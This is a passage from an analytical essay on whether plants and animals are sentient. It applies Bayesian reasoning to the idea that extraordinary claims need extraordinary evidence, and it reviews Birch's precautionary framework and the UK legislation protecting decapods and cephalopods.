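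This is closer to Mikhalevich's way of choosing a default than to Andrews's, since it relies on plant sentience being well supported, and the evidence is too weak for that. The best-known experiment on associative learning in plants failed to replicate, and simple mechanisms could produce most of the other behaviour. The stamens are doubtful as further evidence, because the flower could have inherited a rule that evolved alongside its pollinators, like the one that determines when a parasitoid wasp leaves a patch.

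Could proponents use Andrews's reasons instead? She has three main ones, and they do not all carry over.

Andrews's first argument, in *All Animals are Conscious* (2022), is that the marker method all but guarantees a positive answer for any animal that researchers choose to investigate, even a sponge. But researchers have also investigated plants and found few of the eight criteria, so there is no trilemma about plants to match the one about worms.

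Her second reason is that assuming consciousness leads to better research. Asking how a nematode is conscious suggests experiments, because researchers can change its hunger, give it morphine and record from individual neurons. It is harder to say what the question would add for plants. An experimenter can test whether peas learn, or whether a climbing shoot takes its own movement into account, without assuming that the plants feel anything. The assumption might still encourage people to do these experiments.

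Her third reason, that the absence of a central nervous system does not prove a lack of consciousness, does apply to plants as much as to sponges. A sponge has no neurons, mostly stays in one place and behaves less flexibly than a pea, so it is hard to see why it should get the benefit of the doubt if the pea doesn't. Being an animal is a poor reason to favour the sponge, because counting evolutionary changes does not support feeling in sponges either.

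Andrews could extend her assumption to all living things, or limit it to animals with nervous systems. Sebo considers both options, along with assuming consciousness in everything with complex cognition or in everything that exists, and finds borderline cases for each. Limiting the assumption to animals with nervous systems would include the nematode but exclude the sponge and the pea. This option has the better rationale, since all the creatures we are sure are conscious have nervous systems, although it gives up part of her third reason.

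Sebo argues that different purposes call for different assumptions. He separates the *actual hypothesis*, what we think is true given the evidence, from the *working hypothesis*, what we assume because it helps research. For plants, he thinks the actual hypothesis may have to be that they are not conscious, or are less likely to be conscious than many animals, but that a researcher looking for new questions might do well to assume they are conscious. Working hypotheses can also conflict with each other, because assuming no consciousness can make an experiment simpler to design and interpret.

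When Mallatt and colleagues insist on parsimony, they are talking about what is probably true. When Segundo-Ortin and Calvo ask scientists to take plant sentience seriously as a possibility, they are partly talking about what to investigate. Someone could accept both points, so part of the disagreement disappears. But being useful does not make a working hypothesis more credible, and Henning and Mittelbach's proposal goes beyond usefulness.

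Sebo also warns that someone who explores the idea that all living beings are conscious may lead others to believe it, even if they clearly label it a working hypothesis. Plant scientists had a similar problem after *The Secret Life of Plants*.

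## What makes a claim extraordinary: prior probability and strength of evidence

After choosing a default hypothesis, we still have to decide how much evidence should overturn it. Mallatt and colleagues want a great deal before anyone accepts plant sentience, because they consider it an extraordinary claim. In 2020 they had already used that phrase for the idea that a plant cell combines four older consciousnesses, and asked for "hard evidence". They were echoing a slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous: extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

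### From miracles to Sagan

The idea is much older than Sagan. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traces it to 1708, when Benjamin Bayly wrote that very extraordinary matters "will require a very extraordinary proof". Loxton (2012), in *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence*, found that religious writers had used it for opposite purposes. One invoked it in 1824 against Quaker women who claimed to be prophets, and another argued in 1895 that Christ's miracles had supplied the proof his claims needed. In 1975 the sociologist Marcello Truzzi compared a witness who reports seeing two men shaking hands with one who reports seeing two men floating in the air. Sagan was using his own version by 1977.

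David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) gives the best-known argument that less probable claims need stronger evidence. Hume held that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". If someone says he saw a dead man come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more likely that this happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, thinks people have misused Sagan's slogan because Sagan never defined "extraordinary". Deming follows Hume in calling a claim extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence contradicts it. If people have seen lead fall a million times, we should need more than a million observations of floating lead to believe that it floats. But falling stones are not evidence that a new kind of object, such as an aeroplane, can't fly, because stones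 have no wings or engines.

This standard is too narrow. It implies that plant sentience isn't an extraordinary claim, since nobody has observed a plant failing to feel. Deming says that if one cold fusion experiment produced heat, the evidence would be one to zero in favour of cold fusion unless earlier experiments had been identical in every respect. This ignores what physicists know about how atomic nuclei behave.

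Hume was less strict than Deming makes him. He described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Ice did not contradict anything the prince had seen, because he had never been anywhere cold, but it was unlike everything he had seen. Hume thought that the prince "reasoned justly" and was entitled to very strong testimony. Plant sentience is a similar case. Every creature that we are sure can feel has a nervous system, so a plant that felt something would be unlike anything we know without contradicting any observation. (The prince, of course, was wrong about ice.)

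### Improbable, novel, unwelcome or costly

*Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* (Weinberg, 2024) points out that the answer depends on what "extraordinary" means. People who call plant sentience extraordinary might mean that the idea is novel, unwelcome, harmful to believe if false, or improbable given what we know, but only improbability gives us a reason to think it false.

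Deming gives an example of people confusing novelty with improbability. Some geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid caused a sudden cooling of the climate 12,900 years ago, and cited iridium and signs of widespread fires in sediments of that age. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" would use up the credibility of science. The critics may also have had good objections, but a claim's being spectacular is not a reason to doubt it.

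Plant sentience would be unwelcome to anyone who eats plants to avoid harming animals. Terrill and Veit suspect that many of the replies to Segundo-Ortin and Calvo rest on an unstated conviction that plants matter less than animals. That would explain why some people resist the idea of plant sentience, but it has no bearing on whether plants feel. It also doesn't refute the critics, because the soundness of their arguments about feedback and learning doesn't depend on their motives.

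The neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Zoltan Dienes (2017) distinguish how strong the evidence is from how strong it must be before anyone acts on it. Their paper, *The value of Bayesian statistics for assessing credible evidence of animal sentience*, is a commentary on a proposal by Birch for animal welfare policy. People catch and farm so many fish that a mistake about their pain would be more serious, so a government might reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would otherwise require, even though the number of fish doesn't make pain more likely.

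### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which mathematicians published after Hume's essay appeared, states how far evidence should change a probability:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

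Suppose that 80% of sentient organisms have some marker and 20% of insentient ones do. Finding the marker then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, so it multiplies the odds that an organism is sentient by 4. If the organism had a 20% chance of being sentient, its odds rise from 1:4 to 4:4, a probability of 50%. If it had only a 0.1% chance, its odds rise from 1:999 to 4:999, a probability of about 0.4%. The table extends the calculation. All the figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

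| Evidence found | Starting from 20% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One marker with a ratio of 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| Three such markers, independent of one another | 94% | 6% |
| Five such markers, independent of one another | 99.6% | 51% |
| One marker that 60% of insentient organisms also have | 25% | 0.13% |

As the second column shows, Sagan's slogan is right that an improbable claim needs a higher likelihood ratio to become credible, but the evidence need not be of a special kind. Five ordinary markers would raise the probability of sentience from one in a thousand to slightly more than one half. Deming is right that science has no separate category of extraordinary evidence, but the number of observations can be a poor guide to the likelihood ratio, which is what matters.

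The last row shows why nematodes and severed spinal cords matter so much to the dispute. Each time researchers find a marker in something insentient, the estimated share of insentient systems that have it goes up. If that share reaches 60%, the ratio falls from 4 to 1.33, and the marker raises a probability of 20% only to 25%. This assumes that the worms and cords don't feel, so someone who thinks worms may be sentient should lower the ratio by less.

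We also have some freedom in choosing which insentient things to count. If we included stones, hardly anything insentient would have the marker, and almost any behaviour would look like strong evidence of feeling. The comparison should be with organisms as similar as possible to the one in question. For a pea, we should ask how likely a plant of that complexity would be to behave this way if it felt nothing.

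### Why markers overlap

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several markers is valid only if having one marker does not make another more likely, both among sentient organisms and among insentient ones. Otherwise, the second marker's ratio has to be calculated among organisms that already have the first.

Suppose a second marker also has a ratio of 4 on its own, but among organisms with the first marker, 90% of the sentient ones and 60% of the insentient ones have the second. The second marker then contributes a ratio of only 1.5. Together the two have a ratio of 6 instead of 16 and raise a probability of 20% to 60% instead of 80%.

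Several things make this kind of overlap likely:

- **Shared machinery.** Learning to avoid harm and weighing harm against food both need signals about damage to reach whatever controls movement. An unfeeling animal that can do one of these things has some of what it needs for the other.
- **Shared ancestry.** If ten related species of worm have two markers, they may have inherited both from one ancestor. They would then provide one piece of evidence about how often the markers occur together, not ten.
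- **Shared assumptions.** Researchers trust nearly all the markers because they go with feeling in humans. If that connection fails in insects for some general reason, many of the markers could fail at once.

Hume seems to have thought that testimony could never establish a miracle. John Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, argues that Bayesian reasoning clarifies Hume's argument but doesn't support that claim. According to Millican (2013), Earman uses multiple witnesses as a counterexample, since enough of them could overcome even a very low prior probability. But people who all heard a story from the same source don't count as separate witnesses.

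Rachael Brown (2017) argues in *Not statistically significant, but still scientific* that several weak lines of evidence for sentience can justify precautions for a species if they converge, even if none is statistically significant alone. This is correct only if the lines could have pointed in different directions. An anatomical finding and a behavioural one usually meet this condition better than two learning tests on the same animals.

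### When the behaviour itself is in doubt

So far the calculation has assumed that the organism has the marker. Usually we have only a report that it does, and reports can be wrong. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, the philosopher Peter Millican (2025) argues that Hume's reasoning needs repair on this point. He replaces Hume's maxim with a more modest one: for a report to make an improbable event more likely than not, a false report of that event must be even less probable than the event itself.

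If experiments detect the earlier marker with a ratio of 4 in 80% of organisms that have it and wrongly report it in 20% of those that don't, a positive report is 68% likely for a sentient organism and 32% likely for an insentient one. The ratio falls to about 2.1, and a positive report raises a 20% probability of sentience to about 35% instead of 50%.

The error rate limits how strongly a positive report can support sentience, and no argument about what the behaviour means can raise that limit. Even if every sentient organism had the marker and no insentient one did, a positive report from this kind of experiment would have a likelihood ratio of only 80/20, or 4. Proving that associative learning guarantees feeling would therefore not make a doubtful learning experiment much more persuasive. If the prior probability of sentience were 0.1%, one such report would raise it only to about 0.4%.

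The pea experiment is in this position, since one team reported a positive result and another could not replicate it. If both experiments had the error rates above and made their errors independently, the two results would cancel exactly, leaving the probability where it started. The second experiment was probably less informative than this assumes, because its peas barely followed the light in the first place, so the original finding may retain a little weight.

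Some reports are much less likely than others to be produced by mistake. Millican shows this with lotteries. In a simplified version, a newspaper misprints the winning ticket one week in a hundred, and it reports that ticket 7 has won out of a million tickets. If ticket 7 lost, the chance of a misprint naming it is only about one in a hundred million, because a misprint could name any of the other losing tickets. The report is therefore roughly 100 million times more likely if ticket 7 won than if it lost, and we should be 99% confident that it won. On the most natural reading of Hume's maxim, we should instead disbelieve the report, since a misprint of any kind is far more likely than a win for ticket 7.

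An ordinary newspaper can therefore provide extraordinary evidence if it reports something specific. Experiments on sentience could make more use of specific predictions. A seedling in a Y-shaped maze has only two arms to choose from, so it will often make the predicted choice by chance. Birch makes a more specific prediction about bees, that masking a cue should disrupt three kinds of learning but leave a fourth intact. Chance or a flaw in the apparatus would be less likely to produce exactly that pattern, so finding it would be better evidence.

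### Where priors come from

The starting probability strongly affects all these results, so it needs a justification. Seth and Dienes say that priors should rest on evidence too, particularly on anatomy and physiology. In conditioned place avoidance, for example, an animal learns to stay away from a place where something bad happened to it. They think this might be enough to establish sentience in an octopus but not in a nautilus, a related animal for which they take the prior to favour insentience.

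Anyone who bases a prior on an animal's anatomy should take care not to count the same fact twice. If the octopus gets a higher prior because of its brain, its brain cannot then count as a further marker of sentience. Four of the eight criteria for pain concern the nervous system, so someone whose prior already reflects the anatomy should update only on the other four.

How closely an organism is related to us also affects the prior probability that it is sentient, though this does little to raise the prior for plants. Terrill and Veit cite recent work on insects to show that evolutionary distance need not exclude sentience. If bees feel and evolved the capacity independently of us, that suggests feeling is easier to evolve than we might have thought. But bees have brains, so they are better evidence about other animals with brains than about peas.

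Theories of consciousness also provide priors, but they provide very different ones. Mallatt and colleagues hold that consciousness emerges from complex networks of neurons, a view on which plants have practically no chance of being sentient. On Reber's theory that every cell feels, plant cells certainly do. Someone unsure which theory is right should average the probabilities, giving each theory a weight that reflects how likely it is. For example:

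| Type of theory | Weight | Chance that plants feel if it is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling needs networks of neurons | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Any suitable processing would do | 29% | 2% | 0.58% |
| Every cell feels | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The prior comes to about 1.6%, and most of it comes from a theory that this person thinks almost certainly false.

This also explains why behaviour changes so few people's minds about plants. If feeling requires neurons, nothing a pea does can show that it feels, and if every cell feels, the pea feels regardless of what it does. The pea's abilities matter only on the theory in the middle row. If peas showed a marker that had a likelihood ratio of 4 on that theory and was equally likely whether the other two theories are true or false, the total probability that they feel would rise only from 1.6% to about 3.3%. Applying the ratio to the whole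 prior would give 6%.

### What experts think

Expert opinion is another possible source. Terrill and Veit cite the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, in which 7.23% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that some plants are conscious. The figures were about 65% for fish, 35% for flies and 24% for worms.

The 7% is a share of people, not a probability, and the average probability across everyone surveyed could be quite different. If those 7% were on average 60% confident and everyone else thought the chance was 0.5%, the average would be about 4.7%. If everyone else thought it was 5%, the average would be about 9%. The survey didn't measure how confident people were, so we can't tell which figure is closer.

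The answers may also be misleading. Conscience and Consciousness' *materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) points out that only 2% of respondents accepted or leaned towards conscious particles, far fewer than accepted panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world. Perhaps some panpsychists think particles have only a simpler ingredient of consciousness. If so, answers about plants may also depend on how people understand the word "conscious".

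Philosophers are not specialists in plant physiology, and those who have read the plant studies already have them in mind when they answer. Using their opinion as a prior and then updating on the same studies would count the studies twice. The survey of philosophers is most useful as evidence that belief in plant consciousness is a minority view but not unheard of, which is a reason not to set the prior at exactly zero.

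### Agreeing on the data and disagreeing about plants

Two people can accept every experimental result, agree on how much evidence each marker provides, and still reach opposite conclusions. In the first table, three independent markers bring one person's probability of sentience to 94% and the other's to 6%. Neither has made a mistake in the reasoning. If either is mistaken, the mistake is in the prior, and the new experiments cannot show whose prior is wrong.

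If two people have different priors but agree on the likelihood ratios, enough evidence will bring their estimates close together, unless one of them has a prior of zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. People who hold different theories usually disagree about the ratios as well, so the same experiment can change one person's estimate a lot and the other's not at all.

Treating a bee and a pea differently after they pass the same test is therefore not always a double standard, because the evidence may support a lower prior for the pea. But it would be unfair to also lower the marker's likelihood ratio merely because the pea is a plant, since the prior already accounts for that.

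Dung asked whether a plant that passes a test for sentience is sentient or shows that the test is inadequate. Bayes' rule also lets us avoid choosing between these answers. The plant's success should make us somewhat more confident that it is sentient and somewhat less confident in the test. The lower the prior probability that the plant is sentient, the more the result should reduce our confidence in the test rather than increase our confidence that the plant is sentient.

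### Whether the probabilities mean anything

A doctor can find out how reliable a pregnancy test is by waiting to see who has a baby. Nobody can check a sentience test this way in nonhumans, so a figure like 80% could not come from counting sentient organisms.

The probabilities must therefore be degrees of belief, and critics may object that this makes them guesses expressed as numbers. Seth and Dienes call the worry about subjective priors important but misplaced, because Bayesian reasoning makes everyone's assumptions explicit, so other researchers can examine them. Explicit assumptions are useful here because Mallatt and colleagues call plant sentience extraordinary without saying whether they mean one chance in a hundred or one in a billion, and the strength of evidence needed would differ by a factor of about ten million.

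Explicit assumptions can still be badly supported, though, and a single figure doesn't show how badly, so it is more honest to use a range. If the prior for a plant could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, and the likelihood ratio of its best marker anywhere from 1 to 4, the probability that it feels could be anywhere from 0.1% to about 17%. Even this wide range excludes both near-certainty that the plant feels and a 50% chance that it does.

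Judging which of two organisms is more likely to be sentient is often safer than assigning a probability to each. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, reached no strong conclusions about which non-human beings are conscious, but thought that some are more likely to be than others. We can defend the claim that a bee is more likely to feel than a pea plant without estimating either probability, because the bee has a higher prior on most theories and better evidence from behaviour.

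Assigning a probability to sentience is harder still if sentience comes in degrees. Terrill and Veit suggest that plants might have "quasi-sentience", since complex traits usually evolve gradually. A 10% chance that a plant fully feels differs from certainty that it feels to a tenth of the degree that a pig does, if the latter means anything. Anyone who accepts degrees needs to say how much feeling counts as sentience before giving a probability of it. If Carruthers is right that there is no fact of the matter about which animals are conscious, there is nothing to assign a probability to.

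When estimating the probability that an organism is sentient, lacking an agreed theory is less of a problem than being unable to check the answer. Detectives can give a suspect a 70% chance of being guilty without a theory of crime, and people estimated the chances of rain long before they understood the weather. They could find out later whether they were right, but researchers on sentience mostly can't. Researchers' probabilities can still be consistent with one another and responsive to evidence, but nobody can yet check whether about one in five of the organisms they call 20% likely to be sentient actually are.

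## Who should bear the burden of proof

People have to decide how to treat other organisms long before anyone can check estimates of their sentience. Cooks boil crabs, farmers rear insects for protein and doctors treat patients who cannot speak. The burden of proof therefore concerns both what to believe about an organism and how to treat it before anyone knows whether it is sentient.

The evidence needed to act on a claim can differ from the evidence needed to accept it as established. A doctor who suspects bacterial meningitis gives antibiotics before the laboratory confirms the diagnosis, because a delay could kill the patient and an unnecessary dose does little harm. She would not yet record the diagnosis as established.

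Decisions about animals that may be sentient have the same structure. Let *p* be the probability that an animal can suffer, *H* the harm that a precaution would prevent if it can, and *C* the cost of the precaution. On a simple calculation, the precaution is worth taking when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose that, if crabs can suffer, stunning one before boiling it prevents a harm 50 times as bad as the trouble of stunning it. Anyone who puts the chance that crabs suffer above 2% then has a reason to stun them. Someone who puts it at 10% can consistently say that crabs probably don't suffer, that nobody has proved they do, and that cooks should stun them.

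The sceptic in Birch's dialogue on animal consciousness takes a similar position. He refuses to explain animal behaviour by conscious states, but says that none of his arguments counts against precaution in welfare policy. Some scientists combine scepticism with precaution in practice. Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, mention the biologist Shelley Adamo, who is sceptical about insect sentience but takes precautions in her own laboratory.

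The believer in the dialogue objects that scepticism has done immense harm, because scientists who could speak with authority about suffering on farms and in laboratories stay silent. This objection gives sceptics who favour precautions a reason to say so, since people may otherwise take "unproven" to mean that precautions are unnecessary. It does not justify believing anything on weaker evidence.

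### Dividing the work

When the question is what to believe, whoever makes a claim has to support it, and how much evidence they need depends on the claim. Mallatt and colleagues' complaint about the burden of proof would be fair if Segundo-Ortin and Calvo had claimed that plants feel. But according to Terrill and Veit, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo wanted researchers to take seriously the idea that plants are *possible* candidates for sentience, and it takes much less evidence to show that this question deserves experiments.

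Sceptics who deny that plants feel, or who call the evidence worthless, are doing more than withholding belief, so they should give reasons too. The table sets out a fair way to divide the burden of proof and how far each side has met its part.

| Task | Whose task | Record in the plant dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the organism really does it, and that others can replicate the result | Proponents | Done for the spread of wound signals; not done for associative learning in peas |
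| Show that the behaviour is more likely with feeling than without | Proponents | Not done |
| Say what evidence would count | Sceptics | Mallatt and colleagues have, for example planning without a sensory trail; Bennett denies that any finding about plant cognition could count |
| Apply the same standard to animals | Sceptics | Mostly done; Mallatt and colleagues also discount learning in a severed spinal cord and class nematodes with plants |
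| Defend any defeater they rely on | Sceptics | Partly done; nobody has found two-way electrical signalling in plants, but researchers understand plant signals poorly |

Sceptics should not have to prove that an organism feels nothing. When a commentator suggested requiring such proof before excluding an animal from welfare law, Birch replied that there are no clear standards for evidence of absence. But sceptics need to say in advance what would change their minds, or proponents cannot know which experiments to run.

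The proponents' more serious failure is that they have not linked plants' flexible behaviour to experience. *A critical review of plant sentience* recommends that researchers adopt Birch's approach to invertebrates, which looks for abilities that conscious perception makes easier in humans. Proponents could use it to support this link, but only after showing that plants have some of those abilities.

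Gutfreund applies his standard consistently, because he has the same doubts about animals. But he leaves proponents no evidence to look for, so he cannot fault them for not finding any.

### What each mistake costs

The amount of evidence needed to justify a precaution depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A WellBeing International article on Birch's work reports that, until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns without general anaesthesia. They considered it too risky, and many people believed that newborns could not feel. Research in that decade suggested that babies' behaviour did indicate sentience. Babies who had general anaesthesia also recovered better, so the surgeons had been wrong about the risk.

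*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) describes a similar mistake with an adult. Kate Bainbridge was 26 when inflammation of the brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. The staff presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube or the tube in her windpipe. After she recovered, she wrote that suction through her mouth had been frightening and painful, and that she had tried to hold her breath to escape it.

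These cases show how much harm it can do to wrongly deny sentience, but not how often such denials are wrong. Babies and unresponsive patients have human brains, so their sentience was likely from the start, and doctors should have required strong evidence before dismissing it. Plants have no such similarity to beings we know to be sentient.

Wrongly attributing sentience can also do harm. Mallatt and colleagues warned in 2020 that claims about plant consciousness could misdirect research funding and government policy. The risk to funding seems modest, because a careful experiment on learning in peas would help botanists whatever it showed about feeling. Policy is a greater concern. In 2009 Sir Leszek Borysiewicz, then head of the UK's Medical Research Council, told the House of Lords that regulating research on animals such as crabs would make it harder to use them in place of monkeys and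 other species. If crabs feel nothing, such a rule could increase suffering.

Attributing sentience too widely can also make people give up on protecting animals. Birch objected that Reber's idea of sentient microbes soon becomes "a counsel of despair", because someone whose immune system kills billions of sentient bacteria every day may see no point in worrying about fish. A similar argument, that vegetarians do no good if lettuces suffer too, would fail even if lettuces did suffer, because farm animals eat plants, so a person who wanted to spare plants would usually have a reason to eat less meat.

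The two kinds of error also affect different parties. Unnecessary precautions burden farmers, scientists and consumers, who can complain and lobby, while missing precautions harm babies, patients like Bainbridge and crabs. Lawmakers are therefore likely to hear more about unnecessary precautions than about missing ones.

### A low bar, set on purpose

Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, turned this reasoning into rules for lawmakers. He adapted the precautionary principle in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. In his version, a lack of full certainty about whether animals are sentient does not justify postponing such measures against serious harm to their welfare. He uses "sentience" in the narrow sense of having experiences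 that feel good or bad.

He pointed to the scale of the possible harm, since fisheries catch one to three trillion wild fish a year. Following the philosopher Stephen John, he separated a rule about evidence from a rule about action:

- **Evidence.** For the purposes of animal protection law, one credible indicator of sentience in one species is enough to treat its whole order as sentient. The finding must be statistically significant and come from an experiment that meets normal scientific standards.
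- **Action.** The law should then cover every animal in that order, with cost-effective measures suited to how people treat it.

An order is a fairly broad group, such as the roughly 300 species of octopus, and Birch chose it as a compromise. Nobody could test every species of decapod separately, but crabs and krill are too distantly related for evidence about one to settle the matter for the other.

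This rule sets a low standard for moving from behaviour to legal protection, but not for the experiments themselves. Under it, Elwood and Appel's finding that hermit crabs tolerate stronger shocks in better shells is enough to extend legal protection to all decapods. Birch rejected the more extreme rule of presuming every animal sentient until proven otherwise. He thought it would make research on sentience almost irrelevant to the law and hinder biomedical work on nematodes and fruit flies.

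Birch also answered British bioscience organisations, which had objected when the European Union considered protecting decapods in research. They said that more bureaucracy would drive research abroad without improving welfare. He replied that the same argument would count against regulating research on any animal, and that lawmakers could simplify the paperwork. He took Borysiewicz's objection more seriously, but thought that lighter procedures for crabs than for vertebrates would keep the incentive to use crabs.

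### Too low, too high, or inconsistent

Some commentators thought the bar was too low, and others thought it was too high. Mallatt was sympathetic to precautions for animals but wanted at least two indicators, as did Culum Brown. Michael Woodruff wanted substantially more than one.

In 2005 a European expert panel recommended protecting decapods, mainly because morphine seemed to reduce crabs' defensive responses. Later work on another species suggested that the drug might only have left the crabs temporarily unable to move. Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, replied that by then other evidence for crabs had appeared, including Elwood's, and that lawmakers had still done nothing. He thought they were using the uncertainty of each finding as a reason to put off the whole question.

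Relying on a single significant result also risks false positives. If 20 laboratories look for an indicator in an organism that lacks it, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Journals may then publish that result and not the others. Birch says that his bar should rise if normal scientific standards become stricter. With a threshold of 0.5%, which some psychologists have proposed, the chance of at least one false positive would fall to about 10%. He admits that Elwood's results would then miss the threshold and that someone would have to repeat the experiments with more crabs.

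Other commentators thought the standard of evidence was too high. Heather Browning wanted to accept anecdotes from several reliable observers, which might have led to protection for octopuses much sooner. Birch agreed that anecdotes can teach us about behaviour, but he did not think lawmakers should rely on them. Each side in a dispute over regulation distrusts the other's witnesses, so the standard has to require evidence that both sides can check.

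Colin Klein argued that precautionary reasoning contradicts itself, because it would rule out research on crabs if they might be sentient but require the same research if it might cure cancer. Birch answered that his rules would bring crab research under welfare law, not ban it.

He made two main amendments. The law can now cover an order that nobody has studied if its relatives show indicators of sentience and the family tree makes it likely that the order is sentient too. When the evidence for an indicator is disputed, or there is only one indicator, a government may fund urgent research and review the case soon instead of acting at once. If no new evidence emerges, the government should lean towards protection.

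Birch also considered *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled organism. When an irritating stream of particles hits it, the cell bends away, then reverses the beat of its hairs, contracts, and finally swims off. One specialist noticed that recently fed cells were more likely to stay and keep feeding, which looks like a motivational trade-off. Birch treated this as a hypothesis because it came from informal observation. He said that if experiments confirmed several indicators, lawmakers would have to either drop those indicators or protect the cells, and he was unsure which he would prefer.

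### Crabs and octopuses in British law

The UK government refused to carry over into British law a European treaty article that calls animals sentient beings. After strong criticism, it promised in 2017 to recognise animal sentience in some form. The bill that followed covered only vertebrates, so the government commissioned a team led by Birch at the London School of Economics to review the evidence on cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) and decapods.

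The 2021 review used the eight criteria for pain and set a higher bar than Birch had in 2017. Under its rule, the law should treat members of a group as sentient if researchers have high or very high confidence that the group meets five of the criteria. Fischer and colleagues stress that this is a rule for action. The review's grade of "strong evidence" does not mean that sentience is certain, or even more likely than not.

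The reviewers recommended protecting all cephalopods and all decapods, and the government amended its bill, which became law in April 2022 as the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act. The Act covers lobsters and crayfish, which met only three criteria, as well as true crabs, which met five. Fischer and colleagues explain that reviewers usually apply such findings to broad groups because doing so is simpler, is more consistent and follows precedent. This practice also resembles Birch's amendment about family trees.

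The Act places duties on government but not on cooks. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have given due regard to how their policies affect animals' welfare, and ministers must respond to Parliament. The reviewers had also recommended a ban on boiling decapods alive without stunning them first, but the Act did not make the practice an offence. In one experiment that Birch describes, immersion in boiling water caused intense activity in the animals' nervous systems that lasted between one and two and a half minutes.

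### Sentience candidates

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch replaces the question "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate?", which he thinks people can answer now. An organism is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people identify welfare risks and design precautions. It is an *investigation priority* if it falls short of this, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

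Birch decides what counts as realistic by looking for common ground among scientists who disagree. He ranks theories by the anatomy they require and argues that these scientists can all take the range seriously, even though each thinks most of it is wrong. The most permissive theory requires only a midbrain or a brain structure that does a similar job, such as the insect's central complex.

Jonathan Birch classes all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates, along with octopuses and their close relatives, adult insects, and the suborder of decapods that includes crabs and lobsters. The other decapod suborder, which includes many farmed prawns, is an investigation priority, as are spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematodes. British law covers all decapods, so it goes further than his scheme requires. SelfAwarePatterns notes that his case for insects rests less on pain than on moods, working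 memory and attention.

Candidate status creates a duty even for people who doubt that the animal feels anything. Birch rejects the idea that people who deny that crabs are sentient may boil them alive while people who accept it may not. Someone who kills crabs should find out why scientists think they might suffer. Birch calls it negligence if that person fails to find out and the crabs suffer. He calls it recklessness if the person knows the risk and refuses to take proportionate steps.

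He proposes four tests of whether a precaution is proportionate, which he calls the PARC tests. For a rule that cooks must stun crabs electrically, they would look like this:

1. **Permissibility in principle.** Does the rule violate basic rights or depart too far from shared values? It seems to do neither.
2. **Adequacy.** Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level, or as far as any permissible option could? This is less clear. In lobsters and crayfish, a commercial stunner caused seizure-like activity, and crayfish boiled afterwards still showed a weak response.
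3. **Reasonable necessity.** Does it impose more costs than the aim requires? A ban on selling crabs might fail here if stunning works.
4. **Consistency.** Does it fit with how society treats comparable risks, and does it avoid creating serious new ones?

Birch would let experts settle the scientific question of which organisms are candidates. A panel of at least 150 randomly chosen citizens would then apply the tests, because the answers depend on values, and experts have no special authority on those. Elected politicians would make the final decision.

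Birch says people in the shellfish industry sometimes defend controversial practices, such as removing a shrimp's eyestalks, on the grounds that nobody has proved they cause suffering. He thinks new kinds of farming should work more like drug safety, with the burden of proof on the company, which has to pay for the research. To get a licence, a farm would have to follow a code of good practice, and if none existed it would pay independent experts to write one. He makes an exception for octopuses, which are solitary and easily injured, and thinks it would be proportionate to ban farming them.

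### The New York Declaration

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch helped to organise. It makes three claims:

- There is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds.
- There is at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, decapods and insects.
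- Where there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal.

The first two claims are about belief and the third is about action. By January 2025, according to Birch, 536 scientists and philosophers had signed the declaration. The signatures show wide support for the view, but the signatories chose themselves, so their number does not measure what experts in general believe. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau argued in reply that premature declarations hinder progress.

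Much depends on the meaning of "realistic possibility", a phrase used in both the declaration and Birch's framework. On a scale common in British government, it means a probability of at least 40%. Birch thinks this threshold is far too high but gives no figure of his own, so two people could agree that a possibility is realistic while one means 5% and the other 40%.

### How plants fare

Plants are neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities on Birch's scheme. They have no midbrain or other brain structure that could do its job, so even the most permissive theory in his range excludes them. He considers the possibility that they feel something too speculative to guide policy for now, but he does not claim to have shown that they feel nothing. New evidence could widen the range of theories.

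His earlier rules would probably not have covered plants either, even without the word "animal". A successful replication of the pea experiment would show only classical conditioning, which he does not regard as a credible indicator of sentience.

Evidence about plants also has trouble meeting the requirement that it help people design precautions. Even if someone gave plants a 1% chance of suffering, it would be unclear whether mowing, drought or shade would be bad for them, so nobody could estimate *H* or say what would reduce it. If plants had only neutral experiences, there might be no suffering to prevent.

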